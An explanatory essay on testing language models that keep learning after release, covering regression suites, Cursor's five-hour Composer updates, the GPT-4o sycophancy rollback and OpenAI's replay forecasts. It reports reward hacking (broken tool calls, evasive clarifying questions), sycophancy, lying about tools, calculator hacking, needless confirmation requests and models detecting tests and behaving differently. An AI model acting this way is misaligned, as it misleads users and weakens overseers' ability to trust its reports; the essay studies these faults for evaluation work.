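# Whether release-based regression suites can validate models that keep learning after deployment

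## What does a regression suite assume about the model it tests?

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that developers rerun on each new version of a program to check for regressions, a software engineering term for things that used to work and no longer do. Developers of large language models use these suites similarly. Before replacing an old model, they give it and the new one the same questions and compare the scores. This works well for a model that doesn't change after the test. But some AI systems now change after release, partly because of how people use them, and it is unclear how well earlier test results still describe them.

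### From training to release

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Billions of numbers called weights determine those probabilities, and training adjusts these weights. A checkpoint is one saved, fixed set of weights. Copies of the same checkpoint, run with the same settings, give the same probabilities for the same input, even a year apart.

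*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. While a model serves users, the developer may collect their feedback and train on it, but that training produces a separate set of weights, which nobody outside the company uses until it has passed its own tests. The model serving users is the incumbent, and the updated model proposed to replace it is the candidate. Government testers depend on the same order. They receive a model, run their suite and write a report, and the report describes the product because the developer ships the same weights they tested. The report stays valid until the next release, when everyone tests again.

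### What a pass establishes

Each test in a suite has an input and a rule for grading the output. The inputs might be math problems with known answers, programming tasks with automatic checks, or dangerous requests that the model should refuse. The developer sets a threshold for each group of tests, often relative to the current model. For example, a candidate might have to refuse at least as many dangerous requests as the current model and score no more than a point lower in math. A pass means only that this function, with these settings, met these thresholds on these inputs. The settings matter because the standing instructions, the available tools and the limit on answer length can all change a score even when the weights stay the same.

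When a model passes every test, the rule of three estimates an upper limit on how often it fails on requests of the same kind. Suppose the model fails on an unknown fraction *p* of these requests. The chance that *n* independent requests produce no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So if 1,000 independent cases produce no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, the test would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

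The bound is looser than a perfect score suggests. On a service that handles a million such requests a day, a rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures daily, and lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million cases without a failure. The bound also assumes that the cases are independent, but a thousand rewordings of one trick question are closer to a single case than to a thousand. A regression suite is by design not a fresh sample, because developers fix the failures it catches, and after several releases a perfect score partly reflects those fixes. Even at its best, the bound covers only one version of the model and one kind of input, so it does not carry over to a version with different weights.

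### Two assumptions about time and users

To get from "this checkpoint passed" to "the product is fine", a developer needs the model to be the same tomorrow, and to be the same for everyone. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 position paper, call these temporal and user invariance, and argue that both are wearing away. (A suite can also mislead because its inputs look nothing like what people send, but frozen models have that trouble too.)

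Let *z* be everything inside the system that can affect its next answer, including its weights, stored notes and the conversation so far. The answer to an input *x* is then a draw from a distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). If the system is frozen and carries nothing over between uses, *z* stays fixed, so the distribution depends only on *x* and a test result applies to every user on any day. Once past use can change *z*, the same question may get a different answer next month, or from a colleague's account this afternoon. The suite tests the system at only one value of *z*, usually the value before anyone has used it.

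Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels at which use can change a system.

The first is learning within a conversation. The model reads the earlier turns each time it answers, so they affect its later answers until the conversation ends. A suite made of single questions misses this effect. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to evidence that long exchanges can reduce accuracy and weaken a model's refusals. Adding long conversations to the suite helps, and these tests remain valid because every new conversation starts from the same state.

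At the second level, the system writes to an external store and reads from it later. Examples include chatbot memory, the instruction files that coding agents keep for themselves, and document collections that a model searches before answering. The weights stay fixed, but a user with six months of stored notes can see noticeably different behavior from a user who signed up today. A suite run with an empty store tests the behavior a new user would see.

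At the third level, deployment changes the model's weights, and the changes last beyond the conversation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. When it refuses a request, some users object that they work in security, often truthfully. After thousands of such exchanges, it refuses less often, because the updates change the same weights that hold its safety training. Nobody attacked it or decided to make it more permissive, but its pre-release refusal score no longer describes its behavior.

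That story is hypothetical, and there is little direct evidence about large models that learn this way after deployment. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue mostly from deliberate, one-off training, where side effects are well documented. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can produce bad behavior in unrelated settings. In another case, rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. A regression suite is unlikely to have already had a test for goblins, because a fixed suite covers only the side effects that somebody thought of in advance.

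The two publications disagree about what counts as continual learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative limits the term to changes in a model's weights. It treats memory separately because an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues count all three levels. The narrower usage is helpful when the goal is to repair a system. But whether a test result still applies depends less on what caused a change than on whether the change lasts. For that purpose, a sensible definition falls between the two and includes any lasting change in a deployed system's behavior caused by its own use, whether through stored memory or changed weights.

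### One changing model or millions

Either kind of lasting change can be shared across users or specific to one user, and this may matter more to a tester than the mechanism. Suppose a company pools what it learns from all its users and updates one model. It can copy the current weights at any moment and run the suite on the copy. Testers can no longer assume that the model stays the same after release, but they can still assume that all users have the same model at any given time.

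If each user's activity updates only that user's model, each user has a separate sequence of model versions. The version a person uses, with their adapter, memory or other updates applied, may never have been tested. Personal memory already creates a separate version for each user, though it does not change the weights.

Giving every user separate weights takes far less memory with adapters than with full copies of a model. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behavior while its main weights stay fixed. In the common low-rank kind, called LoRA, training leaves a large matrix *W* unchanged and learns two thin matrices whose product *BA* is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 new numbers, compared with the 16.8 million in *W*. A provider can hold one copy of the main model in memory and load a different adapter for each customer.

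### What is in use in late 2026

Learning within a conversation is universal, and stored memory is a normal feature of commercial products such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is also how most developers get a model to pick up something new on the job. Jessy Lin of Engram, a startup trying to move memory into the weights, said in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that people currently handle the problem by "context engineering", which means arranging and rearranging what the model reads before it answers.

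Models whose weights change through use are rarer, but some have reached paying customers. The best-documented case is Composer, the software company Cursor's coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes retraining it on users' reactions and redeploying it as often as every five hours. Composer is one shared model, and at that point Cursor was only exploring versions for particular organizations. Composer 2.5 was still serving users on November 5, 2026, when outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) logged a fault in it, but it is unclear whether the rapid updates continue.

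Other commercial claims come from companies selling these products or from their investors. The startup Trajectory trains its customers' models on product usage and is already in production with some of them, according to its chief executive's remarks in Pulse 2.0's *Trajectory Raises $15 Million To Build A Platform For Continual Learning*. Radical Ventures, an investor in the enterprise AI company Writer, describes Writer's "self-evolving models" as periodically incorporating recent insights into their weights. Neither account is detailed enough to show how often the weights change or what tests the updated models must pass. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and was still some way off. The commercial cases since then do not really contradict this, since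 they concern specialized products, but they show that a company can ship a model that keeps learning from its users before the frontier laboratories do.

### Models that write their own updates

Research systems go further. In test-time training, a model updates its weights while it handles a task, using the task's inputs. S&P Global (2026) singled out one such method, TTT-E2E, as a possible route to continual learning on tasks with very long inputs. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes its own training data and instructions for the update, which ordinary training then uses to change its weights.

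In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues also removed the training step. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights its own graded answers to practice math problems and a programming session in which it could read and overwrite its weights. The model had 20 runs to examine itself or compare edited and unedited versions on the same problems. The software blocked every standard training method, so each new value had to come from code that the model wrote. Before the model could submit an edit, the researchers' framework tested it once on practice problems that the model could not access. The model then chose whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

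The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions and submitted an edit in the other three. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems that no session had seen, with eight answers per problem, and fewer answers hit the length limit. Every session began from the original weights, so these were eight attempts at one update, not a model that kept learning. A smaller model of the same family, with 9 billion weights, worked without the outside check and submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on 200 unseen problems from 47.5% to zero.

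Two days later the same group published *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), which describes a version whose updates can build on one another. The agent does chores in a simulated household described in text. Between stretches of work it edits its weights, starting from those left by the last session. Over four sessions, one edit passed a confirmation test on 256 reserved tasks. With that edit the agent completed 45.2% of held-out tasks, compared with 41.6% without it. The confirmation test is in effect a small regression suite run on every update. It consisted of household tasks, so an edit could pass it and still damage abilities unrelated to chores.

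These experiments also show that the number of altered weights is a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed. In the math study, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of a single matrix with strong noise, and a model that had solved 58.5% of problems solved none. It makes more sense to measure drift, the change in behavior since the last test, on the outputs. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same outputs. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second, weighted by the first distribution's probabilities. It is zero when the distributions match, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If the incumbent answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, and the candidate answers "yes" 80% of the time, the divergence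 of the candidate from the incumbent is about 0.04 nats.

Anyone who tracks drift will check the data repeatedly, and ordinary statistical tests do not account for this. A test with a 5% false alarm rate keeps that rate only if the tester fixes the amount of data in advance and checks once. If the tester checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first alarm, the rate rises to about 14%. An anytime-valid test requires stronger evidence before it raises an alarm, so its error rate holds however often people check and whenever they stop, but it usually needs more data to reach a conclusion.

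## Can snapshots be tested often enough?

The simplest way to test a changing model is snapshot testing, in which the developer freezes a copy of the model at intervals and runs the regression suite on that copy. If the copy passes, it replaces the version serving users. If it fails, the current version stays in use while the developer repairs or drops the update. The developer also keeps older checkpoints in order to restore an earlier version if a new one causes trouble in use, which is called rollback. Snapshot testing turns continuous updates back into a series of releases, with hours between them instead of months.

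If the live weights keep changing while the suite runs on a copy, the results apply to a model that users no longer have. Cursor avoids this with Composer by training a separate candidate and deploying it only after it passes.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

In the loop that Jackson and colleagues describe, Cursor's software records how users react to Composer's work in the code editor. Cursor uses billions of tokens of these interactions to compute rewards, which score how well the model served the user. Reinforcement learning then adjusts all the model's weights to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. Cursor runs the updated model on its suites, and if it finds no significant regression, it deploys the new checkpoint and starts collecting data again. The cycle takes about five hours, so a user could use four or five versions in a day.

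Cursor hurries mostly because reinforcement learning works best on data that the current model produced. Once the weights change, older interactions show only what an earlier version did. Jackson and colleagues warn that stale data makes it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps. A two-day test would therefore force Cursor either to pause training or to continue on data from an older model.

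The main suite is CursorBench, whose tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task has a description of only 390 characters and requires changing 181 lines of code. Tasks are graded on code quality and efficiency as well as correctness. Smaller suites test for particular habits, such as editing code when the user only asked a question. Cursor repeats the tasks to reduce random variation, and it runs each checkpoint with a fixed copy of the production software so that the tools match what users have. The match may still be imperfect, since Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in it.

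Cursor also keeps changing the suite to stop it from becoming too easy. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench 3 in March 2026. Its successor, Composer 2.5, scores 27.7% on version 4.0 in Cursor's published table, almost certainly because the new tasks are longer and harder. Old scores can't serve as a baseline after a revision like that, so Cursor has to run the incumbent on the new tasks before it can judge a candidate. This is another reason to keep old checkpoints.

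Jackson and colleagues give results from A/B testing, in which some users get the new version and others the old one, as evidence that the updates help. With the updated Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and users' waiting time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report margins of error. They also don't give the thresholds for passing the suites or say how many candidates have failed. Cursor has shown that a company can run a suite on every update at this speed, but outsiders can't tell how hard the suites are to pass.

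### Two faults that training rewarded

Reward hacking is behavior that earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer.

Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Cursor now counts broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem or whether the suites had missed it.

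In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and without a fix, its rate of editing would have fallen steeply. This time Jackson and colleagues say they caught the problem "through monitoring", after which they changed the reward. They don't say whether the affected checkpoints had already passed the suites. If they were monitoring live use, some presumably had. A test for over-eager editing, like the one in the technical report, would not have helped, since a model that asks questions instead of editing would do well on it.

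Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work will complain, and each complaint works as a bug report. This is plausible for a coding assistant, because a programmer who wanted an edit and got a question will notice, but it is much less convincing when users enjoy the fault.

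### An update that users liked

A fault of that kind occurred in April 2025, when an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how the fault got through.

OpenAI released updates much less often than Cursor. It had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, which left time for slow checks. Automated suites covered math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests could block a launch, though they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked at length with each new model, and a small number of users then tried it in an A/B test.

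Results from the automated suites generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody named sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favorable results over these impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

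The A/B result is suspect because the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are also among the measures OpenAI uses in its A/B tests. A test that counts approval will tend to favor a model trained to win it. Composer's A/B figures carry a similar risk, since they also count users' reactions. OpenAI's account is also relevant to anyone who releases many small updates. Each change in this update had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early view was that together they tipped the model into sycophancy.

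The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday started a rollback, which took about 24 hours. The fault was therefore live for up to five days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, gives the product's weekly users as 500 million. At Composer's pace, 24 more updates could have gone out in that time, some trained on reactions from people who liked the flattery.

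Afterwards OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat behavioral faults, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative, to give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases to offer updates to volunteers first. The sycophancy tests would fit into a five-hour cycle, but the hands-on sessions and volunteer trials probably would not.

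A sycophancy test covers a fault that OpenAI now knows about. Its models' habit of mentioning goblins did not show up as a falling test score, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI investigated. A researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included, and the investigation found that its use had risen by 175%. OpenAI connected the habit to the "Nerdy" personality only after GPT-5.4, about four months later. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. Even a suite that counted these mentions could have missed most of the effect if it tested only the default personality.

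The delay also limits what rollback can do. By the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and its training examples contained many goblins. Restoring old weights does not clean the data, so if a model's outputs are used in the next round of training, the developer has to remove the fault from that data too. At Composer's pace, a model would also go through nearly 600 updates in four months, and a developer who went back to the last clean checkpoint would lose everything useful the model had learned since.

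### Failures before the next test

When a suite can detect a fault, testing more often reduces the harm. The expected number of failures is the number of requests per day, times the fraction that trigger the fault, times the days until the next test. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and an update introduces a fault that 1 in every 10,000 triggers. Users would see about 208 failures before the next test if it came five hours later, 1,000 if it came a day later, and 30,000 if it came 30 days later.

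Even a short interval can allow many failures if a model is heavily used. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes an earlier version of Cursor's method for Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint and collect data for the next one. The same 1-in-10,000 fault would cause roughly 2,500 to 3,300 failures in that time.

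The figure of 208 also optimistically assumes that the next test finds the fault. A thousand requests drawn at random have only about a 10% chance of including one that triggers it. If the developer drew a fresh thousand for every test, the fault would survive about ten tests on average and cause about 2,200 failures. A fixed suite could do worse, because if none of its thousand cases triggers the fault, running the same cases again five hours later won't find it either. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of catching the fault takes about 30,000 independent cases.

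### Speed, cost and slow tests

Larger suites cost more to run. Cursor puts the average cost of a CursorBench 4.0 task at $0.68 for Composer 2.5, at public prices. A suite of 1,000 such tasks would cost $680 per run, or about $3,300 a day on a five-hour cycle, which a company can easily afford. A suite of 30,000 would cost about $98,000 a day. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting, the most expensive entry in the table, costs $17.28 per task, so even the 1,000-task suite would cost about $83,000 a day. A developer running its own model would pay less than the public price, but the proportions would be similar.

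Small suites have trouble detecting small regressions. Cursor warns that minor differences in its scores may not be statistically meaningful. With 1,000 tasks and a score near 28%, chance alone can move the result by almost three points in either direction. If each update lowered the true score by 0.3 points, any single comparison with the incumbent would probably miss it, but at this rate of updates the model would be 10 points worse in a week. Comparing each candidate with a much older checkpoint as well as the incumbent would expose this decline, but the chance of at least one wrong verdict would still grow with the number of tests.

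Spending more does little to speed up tests that depend on people. In red teaming, experts try to make a model misbehave, adjusting their approach as they learn how it responds. If a red team needs a week and the model is updated every five hours, the team's report describes a checkpoint that is more than 30 updates old. The developer can pause updates until the report arrives, but then the training data goes stale. It seems more practical to run the automated suite on every candidate and give the red team an occasional snapshot. The red team's findings then apply to the current model only to the extent that it still behaves like the snapshot the team tested.

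The GPT-4o case suggests that this loss matters. The only warning before launch came from people who had spent time with the model, and they could do so because OpenAI's schedule allowed it. A company that shipped every five hours would have had only the suites and the A/B test, and the results of both looked fine.

Cursor's cycle may slow down for reasons unrelated to safety. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the team was shortening the interval for now to keep training stable while it worked out the right settings. He said the team would have to lengthen it as Composer took on longer tasks. Feedback on a task that runs for hours arrives hours later. A longer interval would give testers more time, but the suite would also need longer tasks, which take more time and money to run.

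### One shared model or many

All of these costs are for one shared model, where a single run of the suite covers every user. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that testing a system that keeps learning after each step of adaptation would be ideal, but is infeasible when the steps are frequent and specific to each user. If a million users each had their own version, running the $680 suite once on every version would cost $680 million. With one version for each of a hundred organizations, a run would cost $68,000, which is expensive but possible for a large company.

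A shared model also makes it easier to find faults the suite missed. Because so many people were talking to the same version of GPT-4o, OpenAI could see within days that it had changed. Cursor could notice a falling rate of edits by pooling the behavior of all its users, and A/B tests depend on the same pooling. A user-specific version provides data from only one person. Someone who makes 50 requests a day would meet a 1-in-10,000 fault about once every 200 days, and by then their version might have changed many times.

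## How well does replayed live traffic predict a candidate's behavior?

A regression suite covers only the situations someone put into it, however often it runs. Real users' requests cover a far wider range, and a developer can use them to test a candidate before anyone depends on it. Shadow evaluation means running a candidate on sampled real traffic without showing its answers to users. In the live form, the incumbent answers the user while the candidate receives a copy of the request. The candidate works with websites and files as they are at that moment, and the developer can compare the two answers and look for crashes or delays. The developer has to block or simulate any candidate action with outside effects, because otherwise a user's email, for example, might be sent twice.

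In replay, the developer takes a stored conversation, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has the candidate write the next reply. Developers can reuse the same stored conversations for many checkpoints, which makes comparisons easier, but the websites and files those conversations involve may have changed since.

The alternative to both is to give the candidate to a small share of real users, in an A/B test or a canary release. Only this method shows what people do after reading the candidate's answer, such as accepting an edit, complaining or leaving. It is also the only one that can expose users to the candidate's faulty answers.

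### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested replay on ChatGPT. They sampled user messages at random from recent conversations with the incumbent and cut each conversation off after the sampled message. The candidate then wrote the next reply in a setting as close to the real product as they could make it. An automated audit searched these replies for kinds of misbehavior not yet on the researchers' list, and they added any it found. For each kind on the list, they then fixed a grader, a set of instructions for another language model to judge whether a reply shows that misbehavior. The share of replies flagged by the grader was the forecast. After release, they ran the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compared the rates.

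The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories of behavior. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty. The researchers fixed these forecasts after the release, because they had improved their software in the meantime, but before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

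The study compared replay with two simpler methods. The first was Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI evaluation made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. It is effectively a regression suite, and it covers nine of the 20 categories. The second was to assume that each fault would stay as common as in the previous model.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

In the nine shared categories, a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next 13 times. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these, and the Challenging Prompts suite did so in 7. Three of the suite's six misses were for extremism. None of the four models failed any of the suite's extremism prompts, so its failure rate stayed at zero while the rate in real use changed by factors of about 18, 2.5 and 5.6 (some of these rates come from only a few cases).

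OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error of its forecast rates as a factor of 1.5. This is more informative than the correlation between forecast and actual rates, which was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 pairs of category and release. Fabricated facts appeared in 322 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies and self-harm violations in about 4, so any method that could roughly separate common faults from rare ones would produce a high correlation.

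Some of the GPT-5.4 results from Williams and colleagues show how much the accuracy varied. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

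Replay correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. Overall, though, there was no evidence that it predicted better than assuming GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and the test on the average score gave a p-value of 0.66. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

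Williams and colleagues emphasize the large changes, which matter most for a launch decision. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to look bad on cases selected because they changed. This is a bigger problem for a model updated every five hours than for GPT-5.4, which came about three months after GPT-5.2, because checkpoints a few hours apart should usually differ little, and replay did worst on small changes.

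Replay's advantage over Challenging Prompts in forecasting exact rates is also fragile. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected two errors that had favored replay. The corrections reduced replay's wins from eight of nine categories to six and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. The researchers say this result should not count as confirmatory.

The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A developer who trusted the forecast would have expected the fault to nearly disappear, but its rate tripled. The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues say their audit would have found it before that launch. This supports the use of replay, since nobody was tracking the fault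 at the time, but they ran the check in retrospect and on a single, fairly common fault.

### Where the errors came from

To separate the causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the replay environment or chance. They also isolated the effect of the change in traffic by comparing GPT-5.4's replies on GPT-5.2's conversations with its replies on its own conversations.

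The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch, since fixed, between the reply-generating software they used and the production version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a median error from the environment of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior.

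OpenAI now also compares a replay of the candidate with a replay of the incumbent, so that a bias affecting both largely cancels out. This is probably the best way to use replay for frequent updates, because the developer mainly needs to know whether the candidate is worse than the model it would replace. But improving the replay software can make earlier forecasts harder to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included replay forecasts in April, and by July the software had changed too much for OpenAI to check them fairly. A developer who changes the model every few hours would need to keep the replay software and graders unchanged for much longer than that to tell whether a different result came from the model or from the measurement.

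Traffic also mattered, though less. In the typical category, the misbehavior rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the standing instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations probably make the best test material. A fast cycle helps here because the conversations would be only hours old.

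### Can the model tell that it is a replay?

Models often recognize tests, and a model that behaves well only when tested will pass a suite and fail in use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labeled at least 98.9% of the records from each conventional evaluation as tests. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, so replay looked about as natural as real use on ordinary chat.

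Replay is harder when the model takes actions as well as writing text. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and the results depend on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased candidate on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model was then shown a real session and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the judge chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give.

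OpenAI has used this method on later releases. In replay, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, showed severe misbehavior more often than GPT-5.5. Severe misbehavior means actions that a user would not expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring of Sol's use inside OpenAI showed a rise of similar size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehavior and Sol received 73.

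Astra's written reasoning also showed awareness of being tested more often, in 9.6% of the replays compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so part of the difference from Astra's replays may reflect Astra's habits rather than a flaw in the replay. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This filter works only if Astra writes down its suspicions, and in other tests OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did. The graders for misaligned behavior also rely on that reasoning.

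### What outsiders can do without private conversations

Government testers and academics can't usually obtain a company's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its makers gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

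*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The replays produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, even though WildChat is older than the fault. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader, as an outsider would have to, raised the average error for misaligned behavior only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the margin of error was wide, with 95% of the forecasts falling within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents than for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so the sample contains little that resembles long work with tools.

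An outside evaluator could therefore use WildChat to detect a large change in an ordinary chat model. WildChat would be much less useful for checking a coding model like Composer, and too crude to distinguish updates made five hours apart.

### Replaying every update

OpenAI argues that replay takes a one-time investment in infrastructure, after which better coverage requires more computing power rather than more staff time. That suits rapid updates, since nobody has to write new tests every five hours. The computing bill could still be large. A developer that replayed 200,000 conversations for each candidate, roughly as many as Williams and colleagues had for each of the three earlier models, would generate 960,000 extra replies a day on a five-hour cycle. That is about a tenth of the work of a service with 10 million daily requests. If each of the 20 categories needed its own call to a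 grader, the developer would also need about 19 million grader calls a day. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking for grading, set to reason at length. A cheaper first filter would reduce the bill, as would grading only the replies that differ from the incumbent's.

Even that many replies would be too few to detect small changes. If a fault appears in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a developer would need about 16 million replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase at the usual 5% significance level. As with suite scores, the developer could also compare each candidate with a much older checkpoint, which would reveal small increases that add up.

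Replay also cannot measure very rare faults. OpenAI says that in its experiments replay could not be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault just below that rate would cause nearly 50 failures a day on the same service. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, but that works only if the old conversations contain something that triggers the fault.

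The final step, checking the forecast after release, also needs to change. For GPT-5.4, the researchers measured actual rates from 7 to 21 days after launch. On a five-hour cycle, those measurements, like a red team's report, would come too late for any one candidate, but a developer could check the forecasts for many updates together.

For the ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, software that calls the model directly, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The excluded traffic may contain quite different requests, and a replay gives no direct evidence about it. Software also removed identifying details before the replay to protect privacy, which can distort the test. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI suspected that this removal had caused false alarms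 about fabricated facts.

When a model learns from its users, replaying their conversations can test a candidate on its own training data. The developer has to set some conversations aside for testing and never train on them. Preferably, these would include all the conversations from each selected user, since one person's requests tend to resemble each other.

### The user who cannot react

The most serious limitation is that a replay ends after one reply. The user wrote the earlier messages in response to the incumbent and never saw the candidate's answer, so there is no next message.

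In replay, the candidate only joins conversations in which the incumbent gave the earlier answers. This doesn't matter for some faults. Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits would be visible in single replies, and OpenAI already has a grader for needless requests for confirmation. Flattery is harder to test because, although a grader could flag a flattering reply, replay would not show what happens when a model agrees with someone 20 times in a row and the person grows bolder with each message.

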